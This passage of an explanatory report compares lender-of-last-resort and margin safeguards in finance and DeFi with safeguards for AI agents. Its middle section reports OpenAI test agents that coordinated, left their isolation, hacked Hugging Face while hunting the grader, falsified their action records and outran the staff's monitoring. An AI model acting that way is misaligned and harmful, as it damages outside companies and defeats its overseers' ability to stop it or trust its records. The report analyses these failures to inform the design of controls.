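| Debt to depositors | $90 million | $90 million |
| Owners' stake | $10 million | −$5 million |

If depositors ask for $20 million today, neither bank can pay. Bank A is only short of cash. It can borrow $15 million and repay it as its own borrowers repay their loans. Bank B is insolvent, because it owes more than it owns. A loan would add equally to its cash and its debts, so it would still owe $5 million more than it owns.

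A run can make Bank A insolvent too. If depositors demand $60 million, it has to raise $55 million quickly. Buyers might pay only 80 cents on the dollar for its loans, so it would have to sell $68.75 million of them and lose $13.75 million, which is more than the owners' stake. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others do, even if the bank was sound before the run.

Bagehot gave the classic remedy for a panic in *Lombard Street* (1873), a book on the London money market. He argued that whoever holds the ultimate reserve of cash should lend "quickly, freely, and readily" to anyone with good securities. Later economists condensed his advice into a rule: lend freely, against good collateral, at a high rate of interest. Le Maux warns in *Bagehot for Central Bankers* (2021) that this slogan can mislead people who don't know the banking system it came from.

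Lending freely removes the reason to run. Collateral protects the lender if it misjudges the borrower, though it doesn't prove that the borrower is solvent, since even Bank B has some sound loans to pledge. The purpose of the high rate is more disputed. Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini (2009), in *Bagehot for beginners*, interpret it as a fine on banks that refuse to lend to one another. Banks know a lot about their rivals' finances, and a high rate gives them a reason to use that knowledge before they turn to the central bank. Most later theorists have favoured lending at no interest in a crisis, to keep cash flowing.

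When the finance house Overend, Gurney failed in 1866, the Bank of England had already done much of what Bagehot wanted. It lent £45 million in three months. At the worst point, Bagehot wrote, nobody could borrow even £50,000 of new money anywhere else, even against government bonds.

### October 1907

New York's nearest equivalent to a lender of last resort was the New York Clearing House, through which banks settled the cheques their customers wrote to one another. It could examine its members and arrange loans for them, but few of the city's trust companies belonged to it. These firms competed with banks for deposits under looser rules. They held cash worth about 5% of their deposits, compared with 25% at national banks, according to Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907*. Tallman's 2012 survey of the research, also titled *The Panic of 1907*, adds that the trusts had turned down membership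 in 1903. They would have had to hold 10% in cash, which they thought was too much to accept in return for easier cheque clearing.

On 16 October 1907 two speculators, Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, lost heavily in a failed attempt to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors ran on the banks connected with them. Several of these banks were Clearing House members. The Clearing House inspected their books, lent them money, and forced out Heinze and Morse. Their depositors calmed down after it announced that the banks were solvent.

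Two days after the speculators' losses, news broke that the president of the Knickerbocker Trust was an associate of Morse. Knickerbocker was the second-largest trust in the country, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog. On 21 October its bank asked the Clearing House for a loan on its behalf, and the Clearing House refused because it was keeping its resources for members. The banker J. P. Morgan then asked a younger colleague, Benjamin Strong, to examine Knickerbocker's books. Strong couldn't tell in the time available whether it was solvent, so Morgan declined to help. The next day, after depositors had withdrawn nearly $8 million, Knickerbocker closed.

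Bagehot's rule assumes that a lender can tell good assets from bad quickly enough to act. Strong had only hours to assess Knickerbocker, and it is still unclear whether it was solvent. Tallman finds no unambiguous evidence that it was insolvent, and it reopened in March 1908, but only with $2.4 million of new capital.

Knickerbocker's closure set off runs on other trusts and a shortage of cash on the stock exchange. Trusts normally lent brokers money for the day without collateral. A broker used the money to buy shares, pledged them to a bank for an overnight loan, and repaid the trust by evening. The trusts' troubles interrupted this lending. The interest rate on overnight loans jumped from 9.5% to 70% on the day Knickerbocker closed, and to 100% two days later.

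Morgan changed his mind and decided to help. His team examined other trusts and lent to those it judged solvent. He also collected cash from large companies and sent it to the exchange for brokers to borrow. Depositors still withdrew money from the Trust Company of America for two more weeks. The US Treasury put in over $40 million, but by 25 October it had almost nothing left to add.

On 26 October the Clearing House authorised loan certificates, a device it had used in earlier panics. A member that owed other members $1 million after the day's cheques were netted could pledge securities to the Clearing House and pay with certificates, keeping that much cash for its depositors. The other members had to accept the certificates, which paid them 6% interest and which all members jointly guaranteed.

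But a bank could not hand a certificate to a depositor who wanted cash. Hoag, in *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913*, therefore compares the certificates to loans between members. They stretched the cash members already had, and members also restricted withdrawals the same day. *Liquidity Creation Without a Lender of Last Resort* describes the certificates as bridge loans that covered the few weeks until imported gold brought in new money.

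Gary Gorton and Ellis Tallman argue in *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (2016) that clearing houses also calmed panics by withholding information about individual banks. Since the members had guaranteed one another's certificates, depositors had to judge the group as a whole. This did not help the trusts outside the group. New York's trusts lost 36% of their deposits between August and December, while deposits at the city's national banks rose by about 6%. Across the country, the panic turned a recession into a slump, and industrial output fell 17% in 1908.

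### Why the Federal Reserve followed

New York's leading bankers had managed earlier panics through the Clearing House. In 1907 they found that a panic could start among firms they neither inspected nor supported and still drain cash from their own banks. Moen and Tallman argue that this experience made the bankers value a central bank more highly. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Unlike a private group such as the Clearing House, which can lend only what its members have or can borrow, a central bank can create money that everyone accepts, although the gold standard at first limited how much the Federal Reserve could issue.

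Some historians doubt that the panic proved the need for a central bank. Chicago's trusts belonged to the city's clearing house and stayed relatively steady, so compulsory membership might have been enough in New York. In 1908 Congress let groups of banks issue emergency currency, which Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz credited with preventing a panic in 1914. That is a good argument for private lenders, but the banks needed an act of Congress to issue money the public could spend.

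The problem of outsiders persisted even after the United States had a central bank. The 2008 crisis centred on investment banks, which, like the trusts in 1907, had grown up outside the reach of the lender of last resort. They had no regular access to the Federal Reserve's loans.

### What agents would run short of

Someone can lend money or computing capacity to an AI agent that runs out. If a clinic's booking agents use up their monthly allowance of model calls on the 28th, the model's provider can extend the allowance and bill the clinic later. This resembles a loan to Bank A because the agents work properly and the clinic can pay.

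However, nobody can create computing capacity overnight. A cloud company that lends out a tenth of its chips has a tenth fewer for its own customers. In a general shortage, it would be in Morgan's position, looking for something that others already hold and may want to keep.

A lender of last resort cannot supply trust. If an attacker has stolen the password of an agent that pays a company's invoices, giving the agent more money or computing capacity would only help the attacker. Someone has to find and repair the fault, which may be even harder than Strong's task. An examiner can value a bank's loans one by one, but a compromised agent may behave normally until the attacker has a use for it.

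The nearest substitutes for a lender of last resort come from different providers.

| Remedy | Who can provide it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Cloud and model providers, or the agent's owner in advance | Useless, or worse, if the agent is compromised |
| Rollback to an earlier state | Whoever keeps copies of the data | Cannot recall a payment or an e-mail |
| Revoked credentials | The issuer, or each service that accepts them | Stops the agent's legitimate work too |
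| Emergency patch | The software's developer | Works only where users install it |
| Computer emergency response team | Governments, universities and companies | Can rarely act on other people's systems without permission |

Rollback most resembles a rescue because it can put a damaged system back to work. Suppose an agent starts corrupting a shop's orders at 10 a.m., staff notice at 2 p.m., and the last copy made before the corruption began dates from 9 a.m. Restoring that copy removes the damage, but also five hours of genuine orders. If an attacker got in a week earlier, the 9 a.m. copy may be compromised too.

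Returning systems to an earlier state gets harder when agents from several companies have dealt with one another. If a shop restores its systems to 9 a.m. and its suppliers don't, a supplier may ship goods that the shop has no record of ordering. One company can return all its own systems to the same moment, but nobody in an open ecosystem can require everyone to do so.

Patches have to reach every affected system quickly. Breeden pointed out in her June speech that attackers can study a published patch to discover the flaw it repairs, so anyone who delays installing it becomes an easier target. But rapid distribution can also spread a faulty update, as happened in July 2024, when one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world. A developer can try a patch on a few machines first, but the rest stay exposed in the meantime.

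Computer emergency response teams come closest to a public service. The first opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted thousands of computers. Such teams collect reports, warn other possible victims and help developers coordinate repairs. Unlike the Clearing House, they can help victims who aren't members, but they mostly supply information and expertise, so the victim still needs to have a clean copy to restore.

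An owner can arrange its own backups and spare capacity, but it depends on others to issue patches, send warnings and revoke a stranger's credentials. A group of companies could inspect one another's security and then agree to share engineers and backup systems. But a small supplier outside the group might hold passwords to several members' systems. If an attacker took over the supplier's agents, the members would, like the Clearing House, face a threat from a firm they had never inspected.

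### One bank standing in for another

Banks are considering a more ambitious rescue. In the same speech, Breeden noted that deposit insurance protects customers' access to their money when a bank fails financially. She asked whether a cyberattack calls for something similar, such as "systems that allow one institution to pick up another's basic functions during disruption". Her example was Ukraine's Power Banking programme, launched in 2022, which used generators and backup communications to keep selected bank branches open during blackouts.

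She posed this as a question, alongside two alternatives: key firms might need a completely separate backup system, or the ability to rebuild core systems from scratch on clean machines ("bare metal"). By October 2026 the Bank of England was working with banks on such recovery options, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026). LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* reported that in November UK regulators proposed guidance on managing cyber risk and recovering from incidents, with comments due by 26 February 2027.

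To take over another bank's payments, a stand-in would need a recent record of every customer's balance, in a format its own software could read, and a way to check each customer's identity. A record made at midnight would lack twelve hours of payments if the attack came at noon. Copying every change immediately would close that gap but could also copy the attacker's false entries. The stand-in would also need enough staff and computers to serve perhaps millions of extra people.

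The rescuer would also have to be in working order. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, a Bank of England staff paper by Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, warns that one disruption can hit several financial firms at once because they rely on common technologies. Two banks with the same flawed software might be unable to rescue each other.

A company could apply the idea to its own agents by keeping a backup built on a different developer's model. The backup would need the first agent's instructions and permissions, and a reliable list of its unfinished jobs. It should have its own credentials, so that an attacker who stole the first agent's password couldn't use it to take over the backup. This is feasible within one company, but if unrelated companies were to stand in for one another, each would have to trust a competitor with its customers' data.

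### Does a promised rescue invite risk?

People tend to take more risks when somebody else will bear part of the losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. After the 1866 crisis, *The Economist*, which Bagehot edited, welcomed the Bank of England's apparent promise to support other banks. Thomson Hankey, a director of the Bank, called this "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached in the monetary or banking world", because banks that expected help would keep too little cash of their own.

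Bagehot replied that someone had to lend in a panic and that nobody else had a store of unused cash. This explains who should lend, but doesn't address Hankey's worry about how banks would behave before a panic. Bignon and colleagues offer better evidence from the Bank's archive, which shows that it had fewer problem bills (short-term IOUs that banks traded) as its emergency lending grew. The Bank had apparently become stricter about what it accepted. Moral hazard was therefore manageable for a lender that could inspect collateral and refuse it, but it may not be for every lender.

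The events of 1907 also count against a simple version of Hankey's argument. The Clearing House forced out Heinze and Morse when it rescued their banks, so the rescue was hardly attractive to the people who had caused the trouble. The trusts kept very little cash even though nobody had promised them help, which shows that refusing to promise a rescue does not guarantee caution.

For AI agents, moral hazard depends on who bears the losses. If a company keeps good backups and therefore lets its agents do more, it bears most of the loss when a rollback fails, and the extra risk may be a sensible choice. Moral hazard arises when the agents can harm outsiders, who gain nothing from the company's savings.

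A shared reserve of computing capacity has the usual form of this problem. Suppose ten companies each keep 20 spare servers, then agree to help one another in emergencies. Each might cut its own reserve to 5, leaving 50 in total. That is enough if one company needs 40, but not if two need 40 each at the same time. The group could require each member to keep at least 10 and, as Bagehot's rule would suggest, charge a high price for borrowed servers. Similarly, a bank that expected a rival to take over its payments might neglect its own recovery plans. Regulators could make it pay for the service and still test whether it can recover alone.

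Free help from a response team creates less temptation, because it doesn't repay the victim's losses. Revocation, by contrast, may tempt an owner to keep quiet about a stolen credential and hope the thief does no harm, because reporting the theft means losing the use of the agent until a new credential arrives. Issuers could encourage prompt reports by replacing credentials within minutes, provided they can check that the person asking is the owner.

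## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: measuring what agents pursue

Margin, default funds and emergency loans all depend on measuring a trader's or bank's gains and losses in money. AI agents have no such common measure. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was working towards a score that did not count harm to outsiders. OpenAI ran all the agents and could have stopped them, but it did not discover its part in the attack until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

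### From a message board to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent is supposed to use one specified weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards off to find out the most its models could do. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

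OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next day, an agent stuck on its task left a request for help on an internal service not meant for messages. Other agents found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote before acting. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest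 ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some of the recipients passed parts of their work on to other agents. Each agent had a limited budget, but one that was running low could hand its notes to another with more left, so the project as a whole was not bound by these individual limits.

On 11 July an agent found a way to read private data on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board took part. OpenAI found that they downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day.

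### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

Within hours the agents had worked out the hidden strings in another way. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the grader would also check how they had obtained each string. They spent days looking for details of the grader, and attacked Hugging Face partly because it might hold some. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the agents had obtained the strings. They could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

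OpenAI's account gives more weight to a search for ready-made solutions. The two motives overlapped. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR's view fits better with the fact that many agents already had an answer. But its researchers had no time to check the AI's labels closely, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of their analysis.

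The agents' own scores would have been a poor guide to their behaviour. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their chance of passing, because the results might help others. When one hesitated, another urged it on, arguing that the information would save hundreds of agents. An investigator can usually work out why a trader acted from how the trader made money, because traders at rival firms seldom give up their own profits for one another, but that method would have failed with these agents.

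### One number for owner, broker and regulator

Everyone who supervises a trader works from the same running number, the trader's profit and loss. Suppose a trading firm buys 10,000 shares at $50, using $250,000 of its own money and $250,000 borrowed from its broker. If the price falls to $44, the shares are worth $440,000 and the firm has lost $60,000.

- The firm's owner has told the trader to stop after losing $50,000, so the trader must sell.
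- The broker requires the firm's stake to be at least a quarter of the shares' value. The stake is now $190,000 and the minimum is $110,000, so the broker can wait.
- The regulator subtracts the $60,000 from the firm's capital and checks that enough remains.

The loss limit, the margin and the capital rule are all in dollars, so all three can use the figure directly. The figure changes with every trade in the market, so these controls can take effect while the loss is still growing. The trader can't simply choose the price, because it comes from other people's trades.

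ExploitGym's score had none of these uses. An agent received it only after finishing, so no one could have used it to detect the attack on its third day. It recorded only whether the agent had found the right string, so damage to another company's servers could not lower it.

### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each side should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and some conduct is too hard to prove in court. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that the goals people set for AI systems have similar gaps. One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the reward gives it no reason to go around.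 A person hired to carry boxes would avoid the vase, because law and custom supply terms that the contract leaves out.

Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh return to the problem in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), which considers what institutions markets would need if agents did business throughout the economy.

A simple calculation shows why the gap matters. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for passing a task and 0 otherwise. The task is impossible by the permitted route, but attacking an outside company would give the agent a 5% chance of passing. The attack is worth 0.05 points on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the attack scores better however much damage it does. What the principal wants is closer to

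value = score − harm

On this measure, the attack is worse than giving up if the harm counts for more than 0.05 points. But somebody would have to measure the harm and convert it into points.

OpenAI is trying a remedy that avoids this conversion. It is expanding its use of graders that reward a model in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If stopping earns r points, an attack with a probability p of success no longer pays when r is greater than p. But r can't be too high. If an agent has an honest 30% chance of solving a hard task and stopping earns 0.4 points, it will do better by giving up. With q as the chance of an honest solution, the reward has to satisfy

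p < r < q

A grader that could tell impossible tasks from hard ones could reward stopping only on the impossible ones. But METR notes that even a test's designers can struggle to tell which tasks are impossible.

The calculation assumes that an agent simply maximises its score, which these agents did not always do. Gaps in their instructions were only part of the problem. The instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. One agent paused over whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part.

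Incomplete instructions explain why the score didn't account for the harm, but not why so many agents carried on after recognising it. They may have done so partly because training had rewarded similar conduct. In one case OpenAI found, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system also became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

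### Traders game their measure too

Nick Leeson, a trader for Barings Bank in Singapore, reported profits while hiding his losing trades in a little-known account. He could do this because he also ran the office that recorded his trades. The hidden losses had reached £208 million by the end of 1994 and were heading for more than £800 million when Barings collapsed in February 1995.

But he could not change the exchange's figures. The exchange kept demanding margin, and Barings sent hundreds of millions of pounds to Singapore to support trades that its own reports showed as profitable and almost free of risk. Both sets of figures were in money, so anyone who compared them properly could have seen that something was wrong. A common unit makes such a check possible but does not ensure that anyone does it.

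Traders have more freedom in how they value a position when there is no exchange price. In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's London traders held huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default. They had valued these near the middle of the range of prices dealers quoted. As losses grew, they shifted their valuations towards whichever end of the range made the losses look smaller, a US Senate inquiry found in 2013. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million, and the positions lost at least $6.2 billion in total.

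Some of OpenAI's agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. At least a fifth of those METR studied showed an interest in altering these records, and about 7% did so in small experiments. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated grader rather than people. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found false entries in the transcripts it received.

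Even an accurate profit figure omits the risk a firm creates for others. A unit of the insurer AIG earned steady fees for years by guaranteeing mortgage-backed securities. In 2008 AIG could not raise the collateral its trading partners demanded, and the US government eventually committed about $182 billion to keep its failure from spreading.

Economists have developed separate measures of this danger. One is CoVaR, which Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier set out in a 2016 paper of that name. It compares how much the whole financial system could lose when a particular firm is in distress with how much it could lose when that firm is in its usual state. Suppose the system's losses in the worst 1% of weeks are at least $20 billion when bank A is in its usual state, and at least $32 billion when bank A is in distress. Bank A's contribution is then $12 billion. Bank B might run the same risk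 of losing its own money but contribute only $3 billion. Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a loose connection between a firm's own risk and its contribution to the system's risk.

Finance therefore had the same blind spot as ExploitGym's score. But much of the harm in finance is other people's losses, which are also measured in money. Regulators can estimate these losses from years of market prices and require the most dangerous firms to hold more capital. Regulators of AI agents would have few such prices and little history.

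### Why OpenAI didn't stop them sooner

These tests were under singular governance, since OpenAI ran every agent. Its technical report records several occasions on which staff noticed a problem.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
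| 27 June | An alert that responders traced to ExploitGym agents, which were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The agents had overloaded an internal service and taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
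| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and began stopping the ExploitGym tests |

The 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. Agents had kept working there after Hugging Face shut them out. While investigating, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company on 20 July. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials in response to the attack on its systems, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

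OpenAI therefore had the authority to stop the agents and some of the evidence that it should. The responders on 27 June knew about a message board, but the leaders in charge on 5 July did not understand that one existed or why it mattered. A stock exchange's trading halt doesn't depend on what its leaders understand at the time, because the exchange sets the threshold in advance. OpenAI could have set a simple threshold. These agents were not supposed to exchange messages or reach the internet, so a single instance of either could have triggered a pause. An open ecosystem could not use that rule, because its agents are supposed to interact with strangers.

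OpenAI also had software that reads models' reasoning and flags misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring by studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the software would catch something new.

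### What OpenAI paused

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version it had missed. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still paused on 26 August.

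Central control was useful at this stage. OpenAI could lock away the models, although it took nine days to find the last version, and it could give METR the records of the agents' messages and reasoning. If each of the 1,200 agents had belonged to a different owner, no one could have done either without asking each owner.

OpenAI now sends its most serious alerts to staff at any hour and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It also plans to specify who may stop a run and who may approve resuming it, and is working on tools to shut down tests automatically if nobody responds.

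### Later incidents and lawsuits

Another incident, on 20 September, suggests that detecting a problem sooner may not be enough to stop it quickly. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people intervened. This account comes from California's 16 November lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has yet tested it.

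California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of the incidents public. Most may have been minor, and not all were necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the July attack the most severe such activity the company has found from its models. A company spokesman said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

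Outside authorities may struggle to supervise tests like these, because the models involved never have to be sold. Europe's rules may not cover the research model that OpenAI blamed, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The US cases rely on state powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California is now suing under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws.

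California's lawsuit would impose penalties for some of the harm that the score didn't measure, though only months later. The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. California also wants an order requiring OpenAI to reduce the danger, and complying could cost far more than the penalties.

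## Decentralised finance: safeguards rebuilt in code

OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it ran all of them. Decentralised finance has no single operator. Smart contracts take the place of banks, brokers and clearinghouses. They are programs on a blockchain that hold assets and move them when coded conditions are met. Anyone can take part without giving a name. In these ways, decentralised finance resembles an open agent ecosystem more closely than any stock exchange does, and it has been through several crises since 2020.

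### A loan without a credit check

A bank identifies a borrower before lending, but a smart contract can't, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (Aramonte, Huang and Schrimpf, 2021), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, attributes this requirement to the lack of trust between anonymous parties and the volatile price of crypto collateral.

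Maker, an early lending system on the Ethereum blockchain, issues a dollar stablecoin called dai. In early 2020 it required borrowers to deposit at least $1.50 of ether, Ethereum's own currency, for each dai they borrowed. The table follows a borrower who deposits 10 ether and borrows 1,000 dai.

| Price of ether | Value of collateral | Collateral as a share of the debt | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
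| $194 | $1,940 | 194% | The loan begins |
| $160 | $1,600 | 160% | Nothing, though a careful borrower adds ether or repays some dai |
| $150 | $1,500 | 150% | The loan is at its limit |
| $145 | $1,450 | 145% | The contract puts the ether up for auction |

The contract sells the collateral once its price drops below r·D/Q, where r is the minimum collateral ratio, D is the debt and Q is the number of units of collateral. With a ratio of 1.5, a debt of $1,000 and 10 units of collateral, that price is $150.

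The auction has to raise 1,130 dai because Maker added a 13% penalty to the 1,000 dai debt. At $145 per ether, bidders would pay that for about 7.8 ether. The borrower gets back the other 2.2 ether, worth about $320, and keeps the 1,000 dai they borrowed. The penalty costs the borrower $130, and nobody has to trace them or go to court.

While ether is between $150 and $100, the collateral is still worth more than the debt, which gives bidders some time to act. If the sale happens only when ether has reached $90, the whole deposit raises $900, leaving 100 dai unbacked. The contract therefore needs a prompt price report and prompt buyers. It can't look up a price itself, so it relies on an oracle, a service that copies outside data onto the blockchain.

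### 12 March 2020: collateral for nothing

Ether fell 43% in a day, from $194 to $111, during the market panic over the coronavirus, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* At $111, the loan in the table would still have had $1,110 of collateral, enough to repay the debt. But so many people were trying to move assets that the Ethereum network became congested and transaction fees soared.

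MakerDAO, which governs Maker, is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) whose token holders vote on decisions. Its own account, *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), describes how the auctions broke down. Price reports arrived late, and borrowers struggled to add collateral in time. Only about four participants, known as keepers, were running the programs that bid in auctions. One keeper's program had technical trouble for several hours. Another ran out of dai and couldn't quickly get more, because the exchanges were congested too. The remaining two began bidding close to zero, and often nobody outbid them.

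In MakerDAO's collateral auctions, the last bidder won if ten minutes passed without a better offer. Researchers cited by CoinDesk found that the winner got the collateral free in 1,462 of 3,994 liquidations. They put the losses at $8.325 million, and one borrower lost 35,000 ether. MakerDAO found too little evidence to say whether anybody had planned it.

In the example, a winning bid of zero would have cost the borrower all 10 ether and left 1,000 dai without backing. Across Maker, the shortfall came to about 5.4 million dai. To cover it, the code created new MKR, the token that carries votes in the DAO, and auctioned 20,980 of them for 5.3 million dai. Existing MKR holders bore the loss because each of their tokens now represented a smaller share of the system, as happens to shareholders when a company issues new shares.

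Borrowers had no such remedy. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that the DAO decided against compensating them in September 2020. MKR holders had the votes, and they would probably have had to pay any compensation.

MakerDAO quickly lengthened the auctions. It also voted to accept collateral in USDC, a stablecoin that the company Circle backs with dollars and similar assets. USDC's price doesn't fall when ether's does, but Circle can freeze USDC at any address. MakerDAO maintained that centralised collateral did not make Maker itself centralised.

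In 2021 Maker replaced the auctions with ones in which the price starts high and falls until somebody buys. If the price falls too far, the auction stops and has to be restarted. A buyer without any dai can use a flash loan, which the blockchain cancels unless the borrower repays it within the same transaction. As a result, a single bidder who holds dai can no longer take everything just because nobody else bids for ten minutes.

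### October 2025: a wrong price at Binance

On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened 100% tariffs on China. Over the next day or so, trading platforms forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions, the largest total on record, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. Galaxy, an investment firm, has a financial interest in Binance and Hyperliquid, two of the platforms it discusses.

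Binance is a centralised exchange, so it holds its customers' assets and keeps the trading records. Some customers had posted USDe, a token meant to be worth $1, as collateral. USDe fell to about $0.65 on Binance but hardly moved elsewhere. The law firm Seward & Kissel pointed out that it stayed within 0.3% of $1 on two decentralised exchanges. A Binance customer with $100,000 of USDe could be left with only $65,000 of collateral and lose positions that another exchange would have left open. Two other tokens, which represented deposits of ether and the cryptocurrency SOL, fell by 80% or more on Binance.

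Galaxy's timeline places these falls after the worst of the drop in bitcoin and ether, so Binance's prices probably didn't start the crash, although they deepened it. Binance acknowledged technical problems and paid affected customers about $283 million. Two days later it promised another $300 million, plus $100 million in low-interest loans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). Binance (2025) also announced that it would value the other two tokens at the rate at which holders could exchange them for ether or SOL, instead of at their trading price.

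Binance's own prices had caused some of the damage, but the company had managers who could recognise a mistake, money to compensate for it, and a list of the customers it had hurt.

### Automatic deleveraging

Much of the $19 billion was in perpetual futures, which are bets on a price that have no expiry date. Some centralised exchanges let customers take positions 125 times as large as their own stake, so a move of 0.8% can wipe the stake out. When a price falls too quickly for the exchange to close losing bets in time, it may resort to automatic deleveraging, which closes winning bets to cover the losses. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the first formal analysis of the method.

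For example, trader A puts up $1,000 to bet that 100 coins, priced at $100 each, will rise, and trader B takes the other side. The exchange plans to close A's bet at $91, while A still has $100 left, but the price drops straight to $88. A has lost $1,200 and can pay only $1,000. If the exchange's insurance fund is empty, it closes B's bet at $90, the price at which A's money ran out. B gains $1,000 instead of $1,200, and nothing more if the coin keeps falling.

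Clearinghouses also make other members pay when one defaults, as Nasdaq Clearing did in 2018, but they draw on a fund that can run out. Automatic deleveraging can't run out in the same way, because every loss on a futures contract has an equal gain on the other side, and the exchange pays out only as much of that gain as the losing side can cover.

Hyperliquid is only partly decentralised. Anyone can deposit and withdraw under a pseudonym, but a smaller group controls the price feeds and the list of markets. According to Cointelegraph, it first tries to sell a failing position on the open market, then passes it to a pool of money from other users, and deleverages only if both fail. On 10 October it closed $2.1 billion of positions by deleveraging in 12 minutes. Its founder said afterwards that it had no bad debt, which was possible partly because winning traders had given up some of their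 profits.

Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid's formula took between $45 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than was needed to cover the shortfall. Like most exchanges, Hyperliquid ranks these traders by their profit multiplied by their leverage and closes the positions of those with the highest scores first. Chitra also proves that no rule can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at once.

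The rule can also harm careful investors. A fund might own $1 million of ether and bet the same amount that the price will fall, so that its gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet because it is winning, the fund still holds the ether but is no longer protected as the price falls.

### October 2025 in smart contracts

Aave, a lending system that works much like Maker's, sold about $180 million of collateral during the crash. It was left with about $500,000 of bad or doubtful debt and made an estimated profit of $1.5 million, according to Chaos Labs (2025), a firm that Aave paid to manage its risks. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, told a conference that "DeFi really proved itself", as quoted in Blockworks' *Aave’s Q3 showed resilient revenue and calmer rates*.

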